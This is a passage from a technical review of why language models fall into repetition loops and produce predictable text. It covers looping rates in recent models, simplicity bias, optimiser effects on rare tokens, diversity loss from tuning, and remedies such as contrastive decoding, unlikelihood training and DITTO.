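Lowering the temperature helps a model that has learned the right step and harms one that hasn't. At the root of the first star graph, for example, the training walks take the right branch with probability 0.7. The table shows the chance of jumping back to the start for a network that has learned the right branch and for one that gives each of the five branches a probability of 0.14.

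| Temperature | Knows the right branch | Can't tell the branches apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 1, both networks jump back equally often, but the second still hasn't learned the correct route, so it takes many more steps in wrong branches. In the version with exploration, the trained network needed 67.4 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner needs 24.6. It also failed to reach the goal within the length limit in 28% of cases, which a perfect learner almost never does.

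Calculating from the rules of the task gives similar numbers. If each choice depends only on the current node, a walker that takes the right branch with probability 0.5 needs about 24 steps, and one that takes it with probability 0.14 needs about 87. The network's average was lower than 87, perhaps because the limit cut off its longest walks.

Temperature worked much better in the task with random branches, where the network's errors were small. At temperature 1, the network's walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 steps versus 29.9).

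Real models resemble the harder case. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped, but they still wrote longer answers than their teacher. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 report from the small-model developer Liquid AI, found significant looping even at a temperature of 0.67. Sampling rarely breaks a loop once each repeated token has a probability close to 1.

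High temperatures can also lower a model's scores. When Liquid AI removed nearly all the loops from two models by further training, both scored best close to greedy decoding and worse near temperature 1. Raising the temperature had apparently helped these models mainly by preventing loops. This may not hold for every model, since Google says it optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for a temperature of 1.0.

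### Looping in newer models

Developers and researchers still found loops in models released in 2026, although the rates vary enormously with the model, the task and the definition.

*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, covers six sizes from 0.9 to 375 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers, the largest model looped least, but it still looped in 5.4% of its outputs, and in 7.0% at a temperature of 0.1. Two further stages of training, one aimed at loops, reduced the rate to 0.8%. Among smaller models, Liquid AI measured looping rates of 10.2% for an early checkpoint of its LFM2.5-2.6B on hard mathematics and coding problems, and 22.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples doesn't fix the problem.

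Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, question whether larger models loop less. They built a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They found no significant relationship between looping and size:

| Model | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 56% |
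| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 5% |

The distilled Qwen models loop less as they get larger, as in the contest results, while the Qwen3 models hardly change. These rates aren't comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues, because Duan and colleagues ran the open models at a temperature of 0.6 with a penalty on repeated tokens, and also counted long runs of repeated digits. All kinds of model produced such runs, but repeated sentences came mainly from reasoning models. They occurred in 37% of answers from the 14-billion-weight distilled Qwen and in none from an ordinary chat model of the same size and family.

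Before a model began to repeat sentences word for word, it often went over the same idea in different words. Duan and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal vectors. It caught 64% to 76% of these loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens before they began, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. The timing supports the idea that a model first gets stuck on a hard step and later starts repeating itself word for word.

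The hard step can be recalling a fact. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to name the 88 constellations. In one of them, the first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans". Volans is second to last alphabetically, so the model had probably skipped many names and had almost none left. It could easily continue the numbering but had trouble finding another name. The largest model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* when it reasoned first, and in none when it answered directly.

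Looping also depends on the output format. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), Qwen3-4B looped on 0% of prompts for prose and 21% of prompts for structured output, while Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% and 16%. Correct structured text repeats its format, which may make repetition more probable from the start.

Very high reported rates of looping can reflect a loose definition. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 56.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the 2025 contest looped, whereas Duan and colleagues measured 3.3%. The higher figure includes any answer with a repeated step heading or more than 20 phrases of self-correction. Of the answers counted as looping, 26% were correct, compared with 16% of the others, so many of them were probably not stuck.

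### Is "easy to learn" the same as "simple"?

The proposition doesn't depend on simplicity bias. Any learner, even a table of how often each action occurs, will give the same result if it fits probabilities to data and can't tell the situations apart. Simplicity bias could only explain why a network fails to tell them apart.

Simplicity bias explains looping in the star graph under some definitions of simplicity but not others. The rule for choosing a branch has a short description: start at the goal and trace the connections back to the root. But like parity, the rule is highly sensitive to its input, because swapping the ends of two branches can change the answer. Jumping back to the start doesn't depend on the connections at all, so it is simpler in terms of sensitivity.

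Other steps are hard to learn even though they don't involve a complicated rule. A model may be unable to name the next constellation because that constellation rarely appeared in its training text. A one-layer network may be too small to learn a choice that a 12-layer network can.

The easy action also has to be common in the training data. If the training walks jumped back only 1% of the time, a network would have to confuse more than 99 branches before the jump became its top choice. Reasoning examples contain a lot of backtracking and restating, which may be why most of the chat models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped much less than their reasoning counterparts.

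The experiments contain some direct evidence that networks give an easy action too much probability. The correct probability of jumping back is 0.3 at every point in a walk. On the short branches, the one-layer network gave it 0.53 on average, the two-layer network 0.36, and the 12-layer network 0.29. On the long branches, after 1% of their training, 12-layer networks gave it 0.37 without exploration and 0.43 with it. By the end of training, the network with exploration was close to 0.3. The excess shrinks as the fit improves, as the third link of the hypothesis predicts. The coin example doesn't explain this excess, because these figures are probabilities and not top choices.

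Pipis and colleagues suggest simplicity bias as the cause, but only as a hypothesis. They took these measurements on walks that the networks had generated themselves, so unfamiliar contexts may have added to the excess. Jumping back to the start is also common, not just simple, and the start is the most common label in the training walks. Training small networks on walks that rarely jump back would help separate the effects of simplicity and frequency. If those networks still gave the jump too much probability when the start was hardly more common than the other nodes on the path, frequency would be a poor explanation.

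## Does the bias make text predictable as well as repetitive?

Text can be predictable without looping. A model may overuse common words, avoid unusual constructions or give nearly the same answer every time. Simplicity bias could cause this too, because a network that learns common, simple patterns first will lack the rare ones if its training ends early. Experiments support that prediction for rare words, at least in small models, but much less for whole sentences. Much of the sameness in chat models comes instead from the training they receive after they have learned to predict text.

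### Simple number sequences

Goldblum and colleagues measured how the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) assigns to a number sequence depends on the sequence's complexity. They generated sequences from formulas that combine the position i and the number 2 using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it.

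Researchers gave the models 30 digits of each sequence and added up the log-probabilities the models assigned to the digits. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than a much smaller version did, and became confident after fewer digits.

Goldblum and colleagues regard this preference as useful because real data are far more regular than random data. The preference also adds little loss when the data are random. Suppose a predictor assigns a thousandth of its probability to the string that lists the perfect squares and spreads the rest evenly over all strings of 30 digits. If that string comes up, the predictor's total loss is 6.9, compared with 69 for a predictor that treats every digit as random. If the digits are random, favoring the squares adds only 0.001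 to the loss.

The GPT-3 result therefore doesn't show that the models assign too much probability to simple sequences. A model that infers the formula can predict the remaining digits, and short formulas are easier to infer. That would also explain why the effect was strongest in the largest model. The excess repetition in Guan and Huang's hypothesis should shrink as models fit their data better, whereas the preference for simple sequences grew. Frequency may also play a part, since counting numbers and squares appear in ordinary text much more often than the output of a long formula.

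### Complex sentences

Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, report what looks like the opposite preference. They took 3,204 sentences from Wikipedia and measured the depth of each one's grammatical tree, which increases when clauses sit inside other clauses. Models from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B gave the tokens of deep sentences a higher average log-probability than those of shallow ones. The gap was 0.33 for the largest GPT-2 and 0.41 for Mistral 7B, so a typical token in a deep sentence was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as probable. (The paper's general formula for the score has a minus sign that would reverse this finding, but its discussion assumes the version without one.)

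The two experiments hardly conflict, because they measure different things:

| | Number sequences | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an item complex | A longer shortest formula | A deeper grammatical tree |
| Length of each item | 30 digits | 8 to 40 tokens |
| Score | Sum of log-probabilities | Average log-probability per token |

Tree depth is a poor guide to description length. In "The dog that chased the cat that chased the rat", each added clause makes the tree deeper, but one short rule generates all the clauses.

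Averaging loss per token also favours long sentences, and deep sentences tend to be long. The opening words of a sentence are hard to predict because the model has little context. If each of the first five tokens has a loss of 6 and each later one a loss of 3, the average is 4.5 for a sentence of 10 tokens and 3.5 for one of 30. That gap of 1.0 comes entirely from length, yet it is more than twice the largest gap Kalhan and colleagues measured. The longer sentence is also far less probable overall, with a total loss of 105 against 45.

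Kalhan and colleagues also trained four small models on an artificial language with 67 words and sentences of seven depths. When all depths were equally common, the models came close to equal shares but slightly favoured deeper sentences. In two further versions, the most common depth was four times as common as the rarest. The models diverged from the correct shares by 0.041 when deep sentences were more common and by 0.097 when shallow ones were. Kalhan and colleagues conclude that the learning process itself favours complexity.

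The models may instead have drifted towards equal shares for every depth, though more strongly in one version than in the other. If the shares in the training data change in equal steps from one depth to the next, a model that made every depth equally likely would have a divergence of 0.08 or 0.09, depending on the direction of the comparison. The models trained mostly on shallow sentences did no better than that, and those trained mostly on deep sentences erred towards shallow ones. Equal shares are arguably the simplest distribution to learn, which would make this drift another case of simplicity bias.

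### Rare sentences

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to tell whether a model underestimates the probability of unusual ones. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by using a model in place of English. They trained a GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and used it to generate new sentences, whose exact probabilities they could calculate. They then trained other models on a million of these sentences and tested them on 500,000 more.

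The new models underestimated most of the test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. Underestimation on average is unavoidable, however. If p is the true probability of a sentence and q the model's estimate, the average error over sentences drawn from the language is

Σ p log(q/p) = −KL(p‖q)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence on the right is never negative, so any imperfect model underestimates real sentences on average. The link with rarity is more informative, although part of it may come from length, since longer sentences are usually rarer and small errors at each token add up. A model that underestimates log probability by 0.1 nats per token underestimates the probability of a 10-token sentence by a factor of 2.7 and that of a 50-token sentence by a factor of 148.

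LeBrun and colleagues examined where the missing probability went. They damaged the test sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and found that the model overestimated the probability of the damaged versions. They found no excess in the most probable sentences, where it should have appeared if models overrated what is common. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation at first, but the improvement levelled off.

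The models had therefore spread their probability too widely, which is nearly the opposite of being too predictable. The test covered single sentences of at most 128 tokens, so it provides little evidence about repetition across a long passage. Its result is consistent with two earlier ones. Pure sampling from GPT-2 produced text with higher perplexity than human writing, and Riley and Chiang's random samples repeated themselves about as often as human translations.

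Such a model can still produce predictable text, because developers have to lower the temperature or cut off improbable tokens to keep the damaged sentences out. This also removes rare words that a person would have used. If 5% of the words in human prose fall below the cut-off, a person will use about ten of them in a 200-word passage, while the model will use none. In the comparison by Holtzman and colleagues, top-k sampling at a low temperature rarely looped, but its output was far more predictable than human text.

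### Rare words and the optimiser

Each rare word matters little on its own, but together they make up much of any text. In a collection of educational web pages, 30 tokens account for a third of the text and the rarest 49,059 account for another third, according to *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026). *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn the frequent tokens early and the rare ones substantially later.

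How much later a network learns rare words depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and tracked its loss on words of different frequencies. The network made little or no progress on rare words with plain gradient descent, but improved on words of all frequencies with Adam.

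A simplified model shows why. Suppose each word has its own weight, and its share of the text is π. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α, the remaining error is

(1 − απ)ᵗ × initial error

With α = 10, a word that makes up 5% of the text loses half its error at every step, while a word that makes up 0.001% still has 99% of its error after 100 steps. A much larger α would make the common word's weight overshoot. Adam avoids this problem by dividing each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can still change quickly.

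This effect comes from frequency and doesn't require rare words to be complicated. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced it with a linear model whose inputs were random numbers unrelated to the categories, so no category was simpler than another. Gradient descent still learned the rare categories more slowly. But frequency mattered only because the inputs overlapped. When the inputs were nearly at right angles to one another, gradient descent could learn every category quickly.

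A newer optimiser, Muon, narrows the gap further. It adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all the update's independent directions have equal strength, which stops common patterns from dominating. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All the optimisers did well on the people who appeared most often, but on the rare ones Adam beat gradient descent and Muon beat Adam. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that Muon learned both frequent and rare tokens faster than Adam on TinyStories, the artificial collection of children's stories that Rende and colleagues used.

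A model that learns rare words quickly can still end up giving them the wrong probability. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, showed that Adam can settle on a value that is too low. When a rare token appears, it produces one large gradient that should raise its probability, but that gradient also inflates the average Adam divides by, which shrinks the upward step. In the long gap before the token appears again, the average decays and the small downward steps grow.

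For RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derived the final probability as a share of the true frequency:

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB)

Here q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ sets how slowly the average decays. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, the formula gives:

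| The token occurs once in | κ | Final probability as a share of the true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 82,000 tokens | 1 | 77% |
| 820,000 tokens | 10 | 3% |

When tokens appeared at random intervals, the shortfall was even larger for high values of κ. In a small language model trained with Adam, the rarest tokens typically received about 7% of the probability they should have had. Raising β₂ to 0.999 increased this share to 94%.

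The effect is probably small in the main training of large models, where each batch contains millions of tokens. With 4 million tokens per batch, κ reaches 1 only for tokens that occur about once in 80 million. The effect could matter more in fine-tuning, where batches are smaller, but nobody has measured it in a large model.

### Sameness from tuning

After the main training, developers fine-tune a model on example answers. Many then use preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. Chat models trained this way can be extremely predictable. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and gave the same one more than 94% of the time. On some prompts, the leading option's logit was more than 14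 above its rival's, which means odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature to 2 would still leave the odds above a thousand to one.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace such sameness to typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matching answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. Within these pairs, raters gave higher helpfulness scores to answers to which a base model (one without any tuning) assigned higher probability. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference could be justified, because familiar answers may also be clearer, and correctness ratings don't measure clarity.

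If preference tuning reaches its optimum, the tuned model's probability for an answer y is proportional to

(base probability of y)^γ × e^(r(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here r(y) is the answer's real quality and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, raising probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a γ of 3 changes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

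The direction of the effect is well supported, but it is unclear how large γ is in practice. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ would be 6.7. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total, which gives a γ of only about 1.06.

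Any simplicity bias in the base model would add to this effect. If the base model's odds for a stock phrase are 30% too high, a γ of 3 makes them about 120% too high, because 1.3³ is about 2.2.

The loss of variety doesn't always happen during preference tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through three courses of training, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes in Think and Instruct as percentages of the base model's diversity.

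| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, a reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The training examples for the reasoning model came from only two teacher models, which probably explains its early loss of diversity. Instruct started from the fine-tuned reasoning model and regained some diversity when it trained on examples from more sources. The RL-Zero models, which went straight to reinforcement learning without fine-tuning or preference tuning, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

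The tuned models lost variety of ideas but not of wording. On story prompts, the reasoning model's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its diversity of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This differs from looping, in which the words themselves recur. Some of the lost variety had no value, because it came from the many different wrong answers that base models give. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

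### Telling the causes apart

Comparing a base model with human writing isolates the effects of the main training. As in the earlier test for repetition, researchers could compare the total probability that the model gives to rare words in human-written text with how often those words occur, keeping the temperature at 1 and using no cut-off. If the base model already gives rare words too little probability, preference tuning can't have caused the shortage. Training otherwise identical models with different optimisers would then show how much of the shortage comes from the optimiser.

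Comparing a model just before and just after preference tuning can test for typicality bias. Suppose the model initially gives two equally suitable names for a character probabilities of 4% and 1%. With γ = 3, typicality bias would raise the odds between them from 4:1 to 64:1, but it could not reverse their order. If the name the tuned model uses most was previously unlikely, something else must have promoted it.

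The training examples are one possible cause of the repetition. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that model families lose variety at different stages, and that some models are more varied than the text they should imitate. A cause found in one family therefore may not explain the repetition in others.

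A training experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could tune two copies of a model on preference data, the first with ordinary pairs of answers and the second with pairs that are equally probable under the base model, so that raters could not favour the more typical answer. If the second copy kept its variety and the first lost it, typicality bias would be the cause. If both lost variety equally, the tuning method would be the more likely cause.

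## Which remedies follow from the explanation, and how well do they work?

If models repeat themselves because they learned simple patterns first and still assign them too much probability, subtracting the predictions of an early or weak model should improve their text. Self-contrastive training does this during training, contrastive decoding does it during generation, and both greatly reduce repetition.

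That alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because any penalty on repeated words would do the same. The effect on predictions of human writing is more informative. If a model overrates repetition, removing the excess should reduce its loss on human text, whereas lowering probabilities that were already right should increase the loss.

### Self-contrastive training

Guan and Huang based self-contrastive training directly on their hypothesis:

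1. Train a model briefly and save a checkpoint.
2. Start a new model from a copy of the checkpoint and continue training it. The checkpoint itself stays fixed.
3. At each position in the training text, look at the checkpoint's most probable next token. If that token has already occurred in the text but the real next token has not, multiply the checkpoint's logits by 4 and add them to the new model's logits before computing the loss.
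4. At all other positions, compute the loss as usual.
5. When the held-out loss stops falling, discard the checkpoint and generate text with the new model alone.

Adding the checkpoint's logits gives the sum a strong preference for the repeated token, so the new model can only get the right answer by counteracting that preference. The new model still disfavors the repeated token after the checkpoint is removed.

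The gradient shows how hard the method pushes. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a token's logit is the token's probability, minus one if the token is correct. Gradient descent lowers logits with positive gradients and raises those with negative ones. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and the new model has already learned to prefer the correct one:

| Token | Checkpoint's logit | New model's logit | Ordinary gradient | Combined logit | Self-contrastive gradient |
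|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 2 | 1 | +0.24 | 9 | +0.95 |
| Correct | 1 | 2 | −0.33 | 6 | −0.95 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.0001 |

The push against the repeated token is almost four times as strong as in ordinary training. It stays above 0.5 until the new model's logit for the correct token is 4 higher than its logit for the repeated one, which makes the correct token about 55 times as likely.

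Such a strong push would reduce repetition even in a perfect model. Take a context in which a repeated token comes next 60% of the time and a new token 40% of the time, and suppose that the checkpoint gives exactly these probabilities. Ordinary training would leave them alone. Self-contrastive training adds the checkpoint's logits only in the cases where the new token is correct. If d is the new model's logit for the repeated token minus its logit for the new one, the loss is lowest when

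0.6 · σ(−d) = 0.4 · σ(d + 4 log 1.5), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The solution gives the repeated token a probability of 46%. Greedy decoding then switches to the new token, even though the original probabilities were correct.

Guan and Huang tested the method on the small GPT-2, using 50-token prompts from Wikitext-103 and greedy decoding. They compared it with ScaleGrad and with unlikelihood training, which penalises words that have already appeared.

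| Training | MAUVE (out of 100) | Tokens repeated within 16 tokens | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29 | 41.23% | 23.95% |
| Unlikelihood | 7.16 | 33.91% | 31.90% |
| ScaleGrad | 7.66 | 29.82% | 47.34% |
| Self-contrastive | 17.34 | 23.29% | 57.66% |
| Human text | 100 | 17.38% | 84.20% |

Self-contrastive training did best on every measure, but its output remained far from human text. With a window of 128 tokens, the output's repetition rate was 62.46%, compared with 46.29% for human text. Guan and Huang attribute the remaining loops to the small model's poor use of distant text.

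Nucleus sampling removed most of the repetition without any special training, raising the ordinary model's distinct-4 to 84.75%, about the same as in human text. Self-contrastive training still raised MAUVE from 21.09 to 34.37 on Wikipedia articles, but only from 88.54 to 89.84 on a collection of stories.

Guan and Huang made their checkpoint by fine-tuning the published GPT-2 for one pass over the new data. GPT-2 had already been through its main training, so the checkpoint wasn't early in the sense that the hypothesis requires. Their main comparison also doesn't include a version that uses a fully trained model instead of the checkpoint. If that version worked as well, the order of learning would have little to do with the method's success.

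### Contrastive decoding

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed a method that needs no training. A large model, the expert, and a small one, the amateur, both predict the next token. The decoder scores each token x by

score(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x)

but only considers tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a tenth of the expert's highest. Beam search then looks for the continuation with the best total score. In this invented example, the decoder picks the new word although the expert prefers the repeated one:

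| Candidate | Expert | Amateur | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.56 |
| Informative new word | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Nonsense | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | Excluded (otherwise 6.91) |

The cut-off is essential because without it, the method selects nonsense that is improbable under both models but less so under the expert. Removing the cut-off lowered MAUVE to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

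The next table shows results for Wikipedia prompts, with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 XL as the expert and the smallest GPT-2 as the amateur. Diversity is the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4. Coherence measures how close the continuation is in meaning to the prompt.

| Decoding method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
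| Contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

(MAUVE scores aren't comparable between papers because the models and text lengths differ.) Human raters judged contrastive decoding more coherent than nucleus sampling in 71% of these comparisons and less coherent in 20%.

When Li, Holtzman and colleagues used the same model as both expert and amateur, the output was highly repetitive. The best results came from pairing the largest expert with the smallest amateur, as one would expect if small models share the large model's faults in a stronger form. A trigram model, which predicts each token from only the previous two, was a worse amateur, but its MAUVE score of 0.73 was still far better than that of greedy decoding, which never scored above 0.30 in their tests. Subtracting even crude word statistics may therefore help, though a trigram model's mistakes differ too much from the expert's to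 make it an ideal amateur.

In their measurements, GPT-2 XL, the expert, gave repetitive text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token and human text −3.20. Subtracting the amateur's log-probabilities left contrastive scores of 0.21 for repetitive text and 0.62 for human text. Both scores are positive, so the expert gave both kinds of text more probability than the amateur did, but its advantage was about three times as large on human text. The contrastive score therefore favors text that the expert predicts much better than the amateur, and repetitive text scores lower because the amateur predicts it nearly as well as the expert does.

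*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which Su had helped to develop. Contrastive search uses a single model and lowers a candidate token's score if its internal vector closely resembles that of any earlier token. Raters preferred contrastive search in 65% to 69% of comparisons and contrastive decoding in 30% to 33%, although contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE. A direct penalty on similarity to the preceding text can therefore work at least as well as a contrast with a weaker model.

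O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied a milder version to school mathematics problems. With a 65-billion-weight LLaMA as the expert and a 1.5-billion-weight amateur, accuracy rose from 51.0% to as much as 57.7%. The answers also copied fewer tokens from the prompt. Preventing loops can't explain much of this gain, since excessive repetition spoiled 4 of 100 answers with greedy decoding and 3 with contrastive decoding. But arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8 in the same 100 answers, and accuracy on a test of factual recall fell from 72.2% to 69.9%.

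### Does a small model stand in for an early checkpoint?

Contrastive decoding is relevant to the order of learning only if a small, fully trained model resembles a large model early in training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) provides some evidence that it does. It compared checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion weights at equal perplexity and found that the loss was falling fastest on similar sets of tokens, regardless of model size. Early in training, all the models also gave increasing probability to sentences that were grammatical but false. Only the larger models later learned to give such sentences less probability.

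O'Brien and Lewis made a more direct comparison and found that a partly trained amateur worked better than a fully trained one. This fits the idea that a model early in training has the faults worth subtracting. However, they measured accuracy on mathematics problems, and a partly trained amateur may help only because it is weaker.

A small model probably doesn't resemble a very early checkpoint of a larger one, because such a checkpoint predicts mostly by word frequency. Subtracting the checkpoint's predictions would mainly penalise common words, rather than the copying that a fully trained small model would penalise. Li, Holtzman and colleagues left contrasts with early checkpoints to future work. An experiment could test the resemblance by contrasting one expert with a series of its own checkpoints and with small models of the same perplexity, then counting loops. If a small model is a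 good substitute for a checkpoint, the two models in each matched pair should reduce loops equally.

### Training directly against repetition

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced, doesn't depend on any theory of why models repeat. In its token-level form, it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = − Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every token c that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. If the model gives one of these tokens a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.05 adds only 0.05. A sequence-level form penalises phrases that the model repeats in its own continuations.

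Xu and colleagues argued that this treats useful repetition, such as a recurring name, in the same way as a loop. Their method, DITTO, targets whole sentences. It takes a sentence from the training text, repeats it until the context is full, and trains the model to give each token half the probability it had in the previous copy. If a token had a probability of 0.4 in the first copy, the targets for the next three are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The loss for a token is

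−log(1 − |p − 0.5 · p_previous|)

where p_previous is the token's probability in the copy before. Half the updates use these artificial texts, and the other half are ordinary training. In greedy output, the results were:

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | MAUVE | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 | 25.68 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 | 26.98 |
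| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 | 25.95 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 5.2% | 0.74 | 25.84 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 0.77 | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | | |

The combined form of unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but its continuations often had little to do with the prompt. Raters preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons between the two. Self-reinforcement persisted under unlikelihood training and ScaleGrad, but with DITTO the probability of a repeated sentence fell rapidly.

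The perplexities are the most useful result for the hypothesis. Penalising every used word made the model worse at predicting human text, which suggests that the penalty lowered the probability of repeated words by more than the model had overestimated it. Training against repeated sentences with DITTO lowered its perplexity by about 5%, as expected if the model had been overestimating the probability of continued repetition and DITTO removed the excess. The 10,000 extra training steps might explain part of the gain, although the ordinary model had already reached its best held-out perplexity. Measuring the gain separately for repeated and new tokens would help test this explanation, because removing an excess of repetition should mainly improve predictions of new tokens.

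Even this would not show that simplicity caused the excess. DITTO gives the model examples that its training text almost entirely lacked, and a model could handle long repetition badly just because it had seen so few examples of it. In the star-graph task, too, a small change to the training walks taught a network not to repeat itself.

### Repetition penalties and edits to neurons

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already been used. In the usual version, the decoder divides a positive logit by a constant greater than 1 and multiplies a negative logit by it. A constant of 1.15 reduces a logit of 13 to 11.3, which cuts the token's odds by a factor of about 5.5. A constant of 1.3 reduces it to 10 and cuts the odds by a factor of about 20. Adding 5 to every logit would leave the original probabilities unchanged but strengthen the penalty on this token, so the size of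 the cut has no fixed relation to how much too high the token's probability was.

Lazaridis and colleagues tested the penalty's side effects by asking Gemma 4 models for a long Rust program that needed the same commands many times. With a penalty of 1.3, the E4B model, the second smallest of the four, produced acceptable code in only 8 of 30 attempts. After using the command "writeln!" several times, it switched to "writable!", which doesn't exist. It also ended refusals with phrases such as "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 did not cause these problems, and the largest model wrote acceptable code at every setting.

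They then tried to remove loops by editing the models' weights. In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit. On 96 answers to other prompts, the same edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4. It prevented five loops but caused three new ones, and fewer answers ended naturally.

The best edits for all four models reduced loops on the new prompts from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. These edits changed anywhere from two to more than a thousand neurons, or three larger blocks of neurons in one model. In some settings, random edits of the same size worked about as well. The neurons that seemed most responsible also varied from one loop to the next, so these results don't reveal a single circuit that causes loops.

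Removing a loop often didn't resolve the underlying difficulty. On three hard lists with longer limits, the edit to the largest model reduced the number of answers with exact loops from 24 to 10 out of 48. But answers in which the model kept correcting itself until it reached the limit rose from 6 to 26, and answers that ended naturally fell from 16 to 10.

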